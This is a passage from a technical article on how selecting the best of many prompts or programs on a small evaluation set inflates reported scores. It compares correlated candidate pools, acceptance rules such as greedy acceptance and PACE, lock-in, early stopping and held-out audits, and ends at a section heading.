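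If the errors are independent, share one distribution and have a finite variance, the average lead cannot exceed (N − 1)/√(2N − 1) standard deviations. Viakhirev and colleagues trace this result to two papers of 1954. For 1,000 candidates the limit is 22 standard deviations, while normal noise gives an average lead of 3.24. An engineer therefore can't estimate the inflation well from the size of the noise alone.

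The shape of the distribution of true performance also matters. In Hu and Tang's runs, an occasional rewrite was catastrophically bad. Such failures widen the spread of true performance and so raise r, but they add no good candidates. The normal formula therefore overestimated the winners' true performance.

### Candidates that make the same mistakes

The worked example scored each prompt on its own questions. Most loops instead score all candidates on one selection set, so part of the error is shared by every score. That part averages zero and cannot affect which prompt wins, so only the error specific to each prompt contributes to the inflation.

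If every pair of candidates has errors with correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the individual part is e√(1 − ρ), and this replaces e in the formula for the inflation. For two prompts of equal accuracy p, the correlation follows from the share d of questions that exactly one of them gets right:

1 − ρ = d/(2p(1 − p)).

At 70% accuracy, if two prompts were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on 42% of questions. If this happens on only 8.4%, their correlation ρ is 0.8. For the 1,000 prompts tested on 100 questions, that correlation cuts the inflation from 13.6 points to 4.8. It also raises the winner's expected true accuracy from 72.6% to 74.5%, because real differences between prompts are easier to detect. The error the prompts share still affects the reported score. It has a standard deviation of 4.1 points and is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

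Machine-learning models tend to fail on the same items. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. At the classifiers' average accuracy, that agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their mistakes. They also calculated how many classifiers one can test on 50,000 images and still have a 95% probability that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the truth. The guaranteed number was 257,397 when they ignored the similarity between classifiers, and about four times as many when they took it into account.

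Zhang and Zhao found that ignoring the overlap leads to a large overestimate of the inflation. Their program searched through standard machine-learning models for tabular data and reported the best test score. Multiplying the standard error of one model's accuracy by √(2 ln N) predicted an inflation of 1.30 points. They measured the inflation as the difference between the best test score and the test score of the model that a separate validation set would have chosen. This difference averaged 0.11 points for the first 2 candidates, 0.13 for the first 10 and 0.27 for the first 80, though few searches reached 80 candidates. Shared test rows explain much of the gap between the predicted and measured inflation, but not all of it. The approximation is also too high, and the formula estimates inflation relative to the average candidate, while the comparison model was already a good one.

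The experiment by Viakhirev and colleagues compares shared and separate questions directly. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, they scored eight configurations either on the same 64 questions or on 8 separate questions each. The winner's inflation was 3.5 points with shared questions and 21.4 with separate ones. Much of that gap comes from the shorter tests, since cutting 64 questions to 8 multiplies the standard error by 2.8. The average largest error in the pool grew by a factor of 4.7, so losing the common questions accounts for a further factor of about 1.7. Both designs used 64 labelled questions in total, but sharing them took eight times as many model runs.

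### The effective number of candidates

A pool of similar prompts inflates the winning score as much as a smaller pool of independent ones would, and the size of that smaller pool is called the effective number of candidates. For N equally good prompts whose scores share a correlation ρ, it is the n for which κ_n = √(1 − ρ)κ_N, where κ_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. The effective number for a thousand prompts is 56 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 8 at 0.8.

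Statisticians use the same phrase for other quantities, which can be much smaller. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), the number of independent ratings whose average would be as precise as the average of N correlated ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, so it is about 2 for the thousand prompts with a correlation of 0.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies a similar formula to panels of judge models. Averaging more ratings does not remove an error they all share, but a maximum keeps growing as more individual errors are added.

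A third measure, the participation ratio, describes how many independent directions the candidates' results vary in. It is the square of the sum of the correlation matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. With a common correlation ρ, it equals N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ²), or about 4 for the same thousand prompts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that this measure does not depend on the signs of the correlations, so it is the same for two prompts with opposite errors as for two with identical errors. But the inflation in the higher of the two scores is zero if the errors are identical, 0.56 standard errors if they are independent, and 0.80 if they are exactly opposite.

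### The August 2026 study of prompt pools

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint posted on 28 August, measures the inflation in pools of real prompts. It uses four correctness matrices, tables that record whether the model answered each item correctly with each prompt. The matrices cover three text-classification tasks: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), Subj (whether a sentence is subjective) and AG News (the topic of a news story). The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Drawing N prompts and m items at random from a matrix simulates a search without running the models again.

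The study varied the number of prompts, N, from 1 to 100 and the number of items, m, from 20 to 200. The inflation grew with N and shrank roughly as 1/√m, as expected when noise dominates. It reached 8.8 percentage points on Subj with 100 prompts and 100 items. To check that the resampling resembles a real search, the study also ran EvoPromptGA, which generates new prompts from earlier ones. On all three tasks, the live run's inflation fell within the 90% prediction band from resampling at the same N and m.

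Pools of 105 to 111 prompts behave like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones, according to two estimates of the effective number. The first is the participation ratio, and the second is the number of independent prompts that would produce the measured inflation.

Estimates of 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates look too low for an inflation of 8.8 points. The standard error of a score on 100 right-or-wrong items is at most 5 points, so 8.8 points is at least 1.76 standard errors. Four independent prompts of equal quality would produce an expected inflation of only 1.03 standard errors, and it takes about 16 to reach 1.76. The choice of formula could explain much of the difference, because √(2 ln N) reaches 1.76 at N = 4.7. Dividing the inflation by the spread of all the scores, which includes real differences between prompts, would also give a lower estimate. The pools clearly contain far fewer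 than 100 independent candidates, but the estimates of 1.5 to 3.5 are not suitable values of N for a table of κ_N.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* also groups the prompts in each pool by origin. Prompts written from scratch by a language model had an effective number of 0.017 to 0.041 per prompt, while hand-written prompts and paraphrases or mutations of existing ones had 0.14 to 0.24. The researchers had expected the opposite. Group size may explain part of the difference. The effective number is a participation ratio, which cannot fall below 1, so a group with 0.017 per prompt must contain at least 59 prompts, more than half the pool. An effective number of 2 is 0.03 per prompt in a group of 60 and 0.2 in a group of 10, even if the prompts in both groups are equally alike.

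The study then compared six ways to report the winner:

- the raw winning score
- a simple split of the selection set
- a correction for the expected maximum based on the full number of prompts
- the same correction based on the effective number
- cross-fitting, which chooses on one part of the data, scores on another and then swaps them
- a bootstrap, which estimates the inflation by resampling the items

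It judged them by their bias, their mean squared error and how often their 90% intervals contained the truth. The correction based on the effective number beat the one based on the full number on all three, and no other method had a lower mean squared error. The correction based on the full number overshot so far that it was worse than making no correction. In a hypothetical case with 100 prompts and a standard error of 4 points, a correction of √(2 ln N) standard errors would subtract about 12 points. If the prompts are so similar that the true inflation is only 3 points, the corrected score would be about 9 points too low.

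### Does similarity increase the inflation?

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* reports results that suggest real pools have less inflation than independent candidates, although its title says that correlated pools break best-of-N reporting and its summary says that real pools "inflate this bias" beyond the textbook case of independent candidates. If 100 prompts behave like a handful, their inflation should be below that of 100 independent prompts, which is why the correction for 100 independent prompts overshot. Even the largest measured inflation, 8.8 points on Subj, is below that expected from 100 independent, equally good prompts tested on 100 items, which is 11.5 points at 70% accuracy and 10 points at 80%.

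*On the cover time of the emerging giant* states a theorem about two sets of normal variables with mean zero. If the differences between members of the first set are never more variable than the corresponding differences in the second, the first set's expected maximum is no larger. Positive correlation makes the differences between normal errors less variable, so it cannot increase the inflation of equally good candidates.

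Negative correlations between candidates' scores can increase the inflation. On a task like Subj, one prompt may label too many sentences subjective and another too few, so a sample with many subjective sentences raises the first prompt's score and lowers the second's. But the average correlation in a large pool cannot be strongly negative. Among 100 equally noisy scores, it cannot be below −1/99. Viakhirev and colleagues found positive correlations between all pairs of configurations on all four language benchmarks, and a negatively correlated pair in only one of their five classifier pools. They also prove that specially constructed noise that is uncorrelated but not independent can have a larger expected maximum than any independent noise with the same total variance. None of their real pools came near that extreme.

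Unlike similarity in errors, similarity in true performance raises the inflation, because it lowers r. The preprint's claim would hold for a pool where this effect is larger than the effect of shared mistakes, if the pool is compared with independent prompts that vary widely in quality.

### More candidates or more questions

A loop limited to B model runs can test N candidates on m questions each, where B = N × m. Testing more candidates raises κ_N but leaves fewer questions for each, which lowers r. The next table compares the worked example with two variants, all with B = 10,000 and an average true accuracy of 70%. In one variant, the prompts' errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the other, the errors are independent, but true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 2.

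| Candidates | Questions each | Inflation in the example | Winner's true accuracy in the example | With correlation 0.8 | With spread of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 72.5% | 72.9% | 77.4% |
| 20 | 500 | 2.7 points | 72.6% | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| 50 | 200 | 6.2 points | 72.4% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 10.5 points | 72.0% | 73.5% | 79.2% |
| 200 | 50 | 17.0 points | 71.6% | 73.1% | 78.4% |

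In the worked example, the best split is about 20 prompts with 500 questions each. Testing 1,000 prompts on 10 questions each would waste most of the budget, because about 28 prompts would get all ten right and the loop would have to pick among them at random. The winner's true accuracy would be about 70.6%.

Larger real differences between prompts favour a wider search, because a shorter test is enough to detect them. Correlated errors also favour a wider search. With a correlation of 0.8, the best number of prompts rises from about 20 to about 50, even though the prompts are less independent. Generating more prompts can therefore still help when the effective number is low, provided the new prompts differ in true accuracy.

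*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* reaches similar conclusions from its matrices. On tasks where the prompts were already near their maximum accuracy, it was best to use almost the whole budget on items. Where there was still room to improve, testing more prompts continued to help, even though the effective number of prompts was low.

In every column, the winner's true accuracy changes little near the best split, but the inflation rises steeply with the number of prompts. In the worked example, going from 20 prompts to 50 lowers true accuracy by 0.2 points but more than doubles the inflation, from 2.7 points to 6.2. An engineer who is unsure of the real spread therefore loses little accuracy by choosing fewer prompts and longer tests, and gets a winning score closer to the winner's true accuracy.

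## Accepting changes one after another on the same test items

A loop that works in rounds compares each new candidate with the incumbent, often making dozens of comparisons on the same selection set. Each comparison tests whether the new candidate is better, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of comparisons.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Suppose an engineer compares 100 candidates with a baseline, each on its own test items, using a test that wrongly passes a candidate 5% of the time when it is no better than the baseline. If none of the 100 is better, five will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

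Most loops use a weak test called greedy acceptance, in which a candidate replaces the current version whenever it scores higher, even slightly. Suppose two prompts are equally good overall, but on 10% of questions one is right and the other is wrong. On a set of 40 questions, the new prompt will score higher about 40% of the time. Each such replacement is a false acceptance, because the new prompt is no better. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares the loop to a researcher who tries many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever reaches statistical significance.

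Accepting changes because they score higher also inflates the gains that a loop records. A candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error of the comparison will score higher 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain averages half a standard error, so the loop records an improvement even though true performance has fallen. Hu and Tang prove that if every proposal lowers true performance by the same amount and each round uses fresh items, the incumbent keeps getting worse while every accepted change is recorded as a gain.

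### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false acceptance in 100 tests below 5%, each test may pass a useless candidate only 0.05% of the time. A paired comparison looks at the items that exactly one of the candidate and the incumbent gets right. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most an even chance of winning each of these items, so its chance of winning five without a loss is at most 1/32, which is low enough to pass a single test at 5%. To pass at 0.05%, it needs 11 wins without a loss, and two similar prompts might not disagree on 11 items in the whole selection set.

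The correction also requires the engineer to know how many tests the run will make. If the engineer plans for 100 rounds and the loop continues, the later tests have no error allowance left. Planning for 10,000 rounds makes even the first tests so strict that they miss real improvements.

ZayxShawn says that schemes which use up an error allowance gradually have the same problem, but some of them don't need the number of tests to be known in advance. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the k-th test an error level of δ/[k(k + 1)], where δ is the allowance for the whole run. These levels never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts. With δ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

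Such strict levels reduce a test's power, its chance of accepting a real improvement. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, each observation was a win or a loss, and the candidate won 55% of them. With up to 512 observations, their test accepted this candidate 28.7% of the time at the 5% level but only 4.6% at the level of the tenth test. No test could have accepted it more than 14.6% of the time at that level. The guarantee also requires valid new evidence for each candidate, collected after the loop has chosen it, which a loop with one small selection set doesn't have.

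Their simulated runs of 40 rounds show what the extra strictness gains. On a numerical integration task, a rule that relied on eight paired comparisons made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. The run-wide allowance made none in 2,000 runs and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. Confirming each candidate at a flat 5% level also prevented every false acceptance, with fewer comparisons than the run-wide allowance. In four synthetic settings, the run-wide allowance cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to at most 0.20%, but final performance was lower in all four. Almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, so preventing them gained very little.

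### PACE: a bet on every disagreement

ZayxShawn published PACE in June 2026 as an acceptance rule for open-ended loops. It works as follows:

1. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same item.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, discard the item.
3. Otherwise, bet half of the current wealth, which starts at 1, that the candidate is the one that got it right. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
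4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate. At α = 5% the target is 20.
5. If the items run out first, keep the incumbent.

Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5^8 = 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. With one loss the candidate needs ten wins, and with two losses eleven.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best fair, so the average wealth cannot rise above 1. If the wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, a gambler who stopped at 20 would have more than 1 on average, which is impossible. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the betting lasts. Because of this result, called Ville's inequality, PACE can check after every item and stop early. An ordinary 5% test does not allow that, because every extra look is another opportunity to cross the threshold by chance.

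The fixed bet makes PACE insensitive to small improvements. Over many items, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A prompt that truly adds 2 points and disagrees with the incumbent on 10% of items wins only 60% of them. The wealth then tends to shrink, so PACE will usually reject the prompt even with thousands of items. Betting a fifth of the wealth instead of half would let it grow, but then even a candidate that won every disagreement would need 17 of them to be accepted.

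ZayxShawn compared PACE with greedy acceptance on prompts for Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters answering school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A separate model proposed one edit per round, and the loop reused the same 40 questions to decide whether to accept each edit. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy did not rise on 120 other questions kept for an audit.

In the first regime, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it brought a large gain. The second had no planted gain, and the model sampled its answers at temperature 0.7, so the scores were noisier.

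| Regime | Model | Rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain | 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points |
| Planted gain | 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 points |
| Planted gain | 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points |
| Planted gain | 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 points |
| No planted gain | 0.5B | Greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points |
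| No planted gain | 0.5B | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 points |
| No planted gain | 1.5B | Greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points |
| No planted gain | 1.5B | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 point |
| No planted gain | 3B | Greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 points |
| No planted gain | 3B | PACE | 0.0 | none | 0 points |

With a planted gain, PACE accepted only the one real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. An ordinary paired test of fixed length reached the same accuracy. Greedy acceptance also found the improvement, and its false acceptances did not lower the final accuracy of the 1.5B model. The 20-point difference for the 3B model comes from five runs in which the greedy results had a standard deviation of 30 points, so it may be due to chance. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller gain of about 18 points, greedy acceptance achieved all of it and PACE achieved 14 points.

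When no gain was planted, greedy acceptance kept changing the prompt for no benefit. The damage is clearest for the smallest model, but the 3B model lost nothing even though all its changes were false. PACE's 33% is based on about one acceptance in three runs. The same pattern appeared on a second arithmetic benchmark and on multiple-choice science questions, where greedy loops accepted 12 to 16 changes per run, 67 to 93% of them false.

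The number of accepted changes is stronger evidence than the percentage of them that were false. If two prompts disagree on 10% of questions, the difference between them on a 120-question audit has a standard error of about 3 points, so the audit will label many small real gains as false. A change with no effect also counts as false, though it does no direct harm.

### Where the guarantee stops

PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. If a loop tests 100 candidates that are no better than the incumbent, the limit allows five false acceptances on average. ZayxShawn also tried a rule that controls errors across the whole run, but at a strict setting it missed even the planted improvement.

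The test's error rate is no longer guaranteed if the loop first picks the best of several candidates using the same items. Suppose a loop produces four rewrites, all as good as the current version, and tests only the one that scores highest on those items. If four independent tests each have a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one rewrite passes is 18.5%, and testing only the top scorer can bring the error rate close to that figure.

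Reusing test items also voids the error guarantee. PACE's bets are fair only if a candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most an even chance of winning the next disagreement, given everything that has happened so far. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) calls this PACE's conditional-fairness assumption. On reused items, the assumption can fail in either direction. A proposer that has read the incumbent's failures may write advice that fits those particular questions, which favours the candidate. An incumbent that won through luck on the same items has an unfair advantage over later candidates. Xu and colleagues note that repeatedly querying the same validation data can invalidate a stated error rate unless the protocol limits how much information the queries reveal.

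### Lock-in

Suppose an incumbent has a true accuracy of 65% but got 13 of the 16 selection items right, or 81%. A new candidate with a true accuracy of 70% must get at least 14 right to replace it. If the two prompts' mistakes are unrelated, this happens 10% of the time. If the loop tested both on 16 fresh items, the better candidate would score higher slightly more than half the time.

Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. The incumbent's luck stays in its stored score and raises the score that every later candidate must beat. This also stops bad changes. A candidate with a true accuracy of 60% would beat the lucky incumbent only 2% of the time, but would win about a third of the comparisons on fresh items. Whether lock-in hurts a loop therefore depends on how many of the later proposals are good and whether they share the incumbent's luck, since a close rewrite may get the same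 lucky items right.

### Scoring every candidate on 600 held-out items

In experiments from October 2026, Hu and Tang measured how good the proposals are. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for GSM8K and for two classification tasks, TREC (50 types of question) and Banking77 (77 kinds of request to a bank). In each round, the model saw four questions it had got wrong and then wrote four rewrites. In one group of runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, including those the loop rejected, on 600 held-out items.

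The first rewrites of the one-sentence starting instruction often improved on it, and on TREC 75 to 100% of them did. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. On average, these later rewrites lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Rewrites written by a 14-billion-parameter model were little better.

Hu and Tang also used these runs to test the formula for the winner's inflation. They split the 600 items into a mock selection set and a remainder, picked each round's best rewrite on the mock set, and measured its lead over the round's average on both parts. The shrinkage factor should equal the ratio of the two leads. Across nine settings and mock sets of 8 to 256 items, the predicted ratio differed from the observed ratio by 0.064 on average. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution with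 the actual distribution of held-out effects. The inputs came from the same runs as the outcomes, so the result supports the form of the model more than its ability to forecast.

A harder check used ordinary loops and took the prior from a separate pilot. Loops accepted a rewrite in the first round 72 times. On average, the measured gain exceeded the held-out gain by 9.1 points with 16 selection items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The model predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. These averages are close, but there were large errors in single settings. With 16 items, the predicted overstatement for the 1.5B model was 5.9 points on TREC and 7.0 on Banking77, while the actual overstatement was 1.9 and 12.9.

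Later acceptances overstated their gains less than they would have on fresh items. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the model for fresh items. This fits lock-in, because the overstatement of an accepted gain equals the rise in the incumbent's inflation, and an incumbent that is already inflated leaves less room for a further rise. The incumbent's total inflation still grew over the rounds. Measured relative to the starting instruction's own luck, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20 with 16 items, and rose from 0.0 to 1.7 with 256 items.

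It is less clear that lock-in makes a loop miss real improvements. In rounds 11 to 20 of the runs with full held-out scores, only 1.7% of rewrites scored above the incumbent on the selection set, but 16% did so on the held-out items. Most of the difference comes from gains below 1.8 points, which are too small to distinguish from zero with 600 items. Hu and Tang also tried drawing a new set of 64 items in every round on TREC. Over three runs, these loops accepted 33 rewrites, compared with 16 for loops that reused their items, and 39% were harmful, compared with 25%. They ended with a gain of 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for the loops that reused items. There were only three runs per version, and the loops with new items had fewer usable rewrites to choose from, but the result suggests that lock-in can protect a loop when most proposals are harmful.

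### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang then wrote down their hypotheses and design before a second set of runs. Each loop ran for up to 20 rounds of four rewrites, and each version ran with eight random seeds. The failures shown to the proposer came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scores. The table gives the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

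| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 64 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

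The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256 items. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and just short of significance on Banking77.

A larger selection set produced a better instruction on some tasks but not all. On TREC, going from 16 items to 256 added 10.5 points of held-out accuracy for the 1.5B model and 6.4 for the 7B model. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. On Banking77 there was nothing to gain at any size, yet in the loops with 16 items the measured improvement averaged 12.5 points while true accuracy hardly changed. In exploratory runs with three seeds, true accuracy had fallen by 5.4 points.

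### Current models, GEPA and MIPROv2

The loops in that study started from one-sentence instructions, which are easy to improve, so Hu and Tang reran them with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction that the model had written in an earlier run. They also measured the validation scores of GEPA and MIPROv2. The next table gives the gain each method showed on its selection set and its gain on 600 held-out items.

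| Method and task | Reported, 16 items | Held-out, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Held-out, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from a competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop from a competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong start, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
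| GEPA from a strong start, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These gaps concern the validation scores on which the optimizers select, not GEPA's published accuracies, which come from separate test sets.

The larger selection set roughly doubled MIPROv2's real gain on TREC but did not detectably help GEPA. MIPROv2 scored much the same instructions in both versions, so more items meant better measurements. GEPA had a fixed budget of 2,250 scored answers in its runs from the one-sentence start, so it built a pool of 91 programs with 16 validation items but only 9 with 256. Searching more programs made up for the noisier choice with 16 items, but it also gave more programs a chance to score well by luck.

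The inflation formula, applied to GEPA's pool size and score noise, predicted the pattern of overstatement correctly but underestimated its size. Wherever the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. The formula treats the pool as a fresh sample, but GEPA builds its pool by revising programs that already scored well on the same items.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found a smaller gap in 17 prompts edited by an optimizer that also learned from its validation items. The prompts gained 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 on the test items. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the validation items, nine also improved on the test items.

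### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

The pre-registered study also compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The first was a paired test at the 5% level. The second, select-then-confirm, picked the best rewrite on half of the selection items and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The third was a Bayesian rule that used a prior from pilot runs and accepted a rewrite only if its expected true gain was positive. With 16 items, the held-out gains in points were:

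| Model and task | Greedy | Paired test | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Pooled over the four settings, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower and the Bayesian rule 2.1 points lower, but neither difference was significant. The paired test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, none of them harmful. The greedy rule accepted 69, of which 19 were harmful, but the other 50 included the changes that raised accuracy on TREC.

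When Hu and Tang examined single decisions on fresh items, the stricter rules did better with 16 items. The average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28. PACE raised it by only 0.02, because 16 items rarely contain the eight disagreements it requires. With 128 items, PACE gained 0.43 points per decision and greedy acceptance gained 0.50.

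Hu and Tang did not run PACE itself in complete loops, but in exploratory runs they tried a related betting test that adjusts the size of its bets. With 16 items, the test never accepted a change. With 64 items on TREC, it gained 16.0 points for the 1.5B model, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance, and 5.9 points for the 7B model, compared with 15.4. On Banking77, it kept the starting instruction and so avoided the 3.6-point loss that greedy loops had in these runs.

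ZayxShawn recommends acceptance tests as a sensible default, but Hu and Tang do not recommend the ones they tried as a general remedy. Differences in experimental design explain much of the disagreement. ZayxShawn's loops contained either one very large improvement or none, and a strict test loses little in either case. Hu and Tang's loops on TREC improved in several steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, the first round supplied only 38 to 54% of the final gain, so a rule that rejected the later steps lost real accuracy. ZayxShawn's selection sets were also larger, with 40 items in most runs.

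How the incumbent is scored may also matter. PACE reruns the incumbent in each comparison, which gives it new sampled answers in the noisy regime. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once per item and stored the result, so a lucky incumbent kept its score. Their greedy loops with 16 items made about two acceptances per run, compared with 13 to 21 in ZayxShawn's noisy regime. This lock-in had already made greedy acceptance stricter, so a formal test had fewer acceptances to prevent.

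ZayxShawn provides strong evidence on the number of needless changes but weak evidence on final accuracy, where only the smallest model did clearly worse under greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang provide better evidence on final accuracy because they fixed their comparisons in advance and used eight seeds. However, they tested only short instructions and left PACE out of their large study.

A third study, *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), found large benefits from replacing the greedy rule that SkillOpt uses to accept edits to its file of advice. The new rule can give more weight to breaking a solved item than to fixing a failed one. It also requires an edit's wins to pass an exact statistical test and limits the share of solved items that an edit may break. The final score rose in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing results item by item accounted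 for 6.2 of those points, and the statistical test added the other 2.5.

Greedy acceptance did much more damage in those runs. On a benchmark of advanced mathematics, the edits it accepted broke 27 to 39% of the items already solved with the skill file. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for the final scores and tuned their rule's settings on held-out data. They also acknowledge that their error rate applies to one comparison and that they don't control the error across a whole run, because it reuses the validation items.

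A strict acceptance rule is most useful when accepted edits often break things that worked, or when every change to a deployed system is a burden in itself. When the selection set is small and there are many modest improvements to find, a strict rule mainly prevents progress.

### Stopping earlier

A loop can also limit the number of tests by stopping early. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, reverse the bet, so that wealth grows when new candidates fail to add at least one point. A new bet starts in every round, and the loop stops when any bet's wealth reaches 20. It then returns the incumbent from just before that bet began. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, SkillOpt stopped at round 4 instead of 40 and returned its version from round 1. That version scored 82.43% on unseen questions, compared with 82.00% for the full run, and stopping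 early used 91.6% fewer tokens.

The saving is more certain than the accuracy gain of 0.4 points. Lock-in is a risk here too, since an incumbent with a lucky score makes good candidates look useless and could stop the loop too soon. How much improvement is lost by stopping early also depends on the model. In Hu and Tang's runs from one-sentence instructions, Qwen3.5-4B made essentially all its progress in the first round, while the Qwen2.5 models made about half of their gain on TREC in later rounds.

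### A 64-item audit

Even under select-then-confirm, which accepts changes more strictly, the final selection score with 16 items was 10 to 18 points too high. Hu and Tang therefore added a separate check. They scored only the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds, using 64 items that had played no part in selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 items uses to score its candidates.

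Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the error to 5.7 points. Shrinking each accepted gain by a factor estimated from the loop's own scores also removed most of the bias and required no extra evaluations. It left an error of 10.7 points, however, because differences between candidates do not reveal an error that they all share.

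An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average true gain in those runs, 6.2 points. The audit can reveal that a reported gain of 25 points is really 2, but it cannot distinguish a gain of 2 points from a gain of 4, which would take a few hundred items at the rates of disagreement in these tasks. A small audit also adds less when the selection set is large. With 256 selection items, the loop's own report had an error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-item audit.

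## Luck and memorization in program search and research agents

A program that wins a search can do worse on new tasks because its score was lucky or because it fits the particular items in the selection set. Suppose a loop writes programs that sort customers' emails by topic and scores them on 200 emails. One program is lucky because its general rule happens to suit those 200 unusually well. Another has memorized the test, using a list of the 200 senders with the right topic for each. Both score 95%, and both will do worse on next month's mail.

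Luck can come from the random draws in one evaluation, such as a model's sampled answers, or from the choice of items. The causes make different predictions:

| Cause of the high score | Score when run again on the same items | Score on new items | True performance as the search continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky random draws | Falls | Falls | Rises slowly or levels off |
| Lucky choice of items | Stays high | Falls | Rises slowly or levels off |
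| Memorized items | Stays high | Falls | Can fall |

The last column follows from the normal model, where the winner's expected true performance, μ + rσκ_N, never falls as the number of candidates grows. If a search memorizes, the winner's true performance can fall, because the search may replace a general rule with one that fits a few more of the items used for scoring. But a decline alone doesn't prove memorization. If some programs have much less reliable scores than others, a longer search gives them more chances to score high by luck, which can also lower the winner's true performance.

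Running a program again shows only whether lucky draws raised its score. To tell lucky items from memorized ones, an experimenter has to control what the search can learn about the items.

### Medals lost in the final choice

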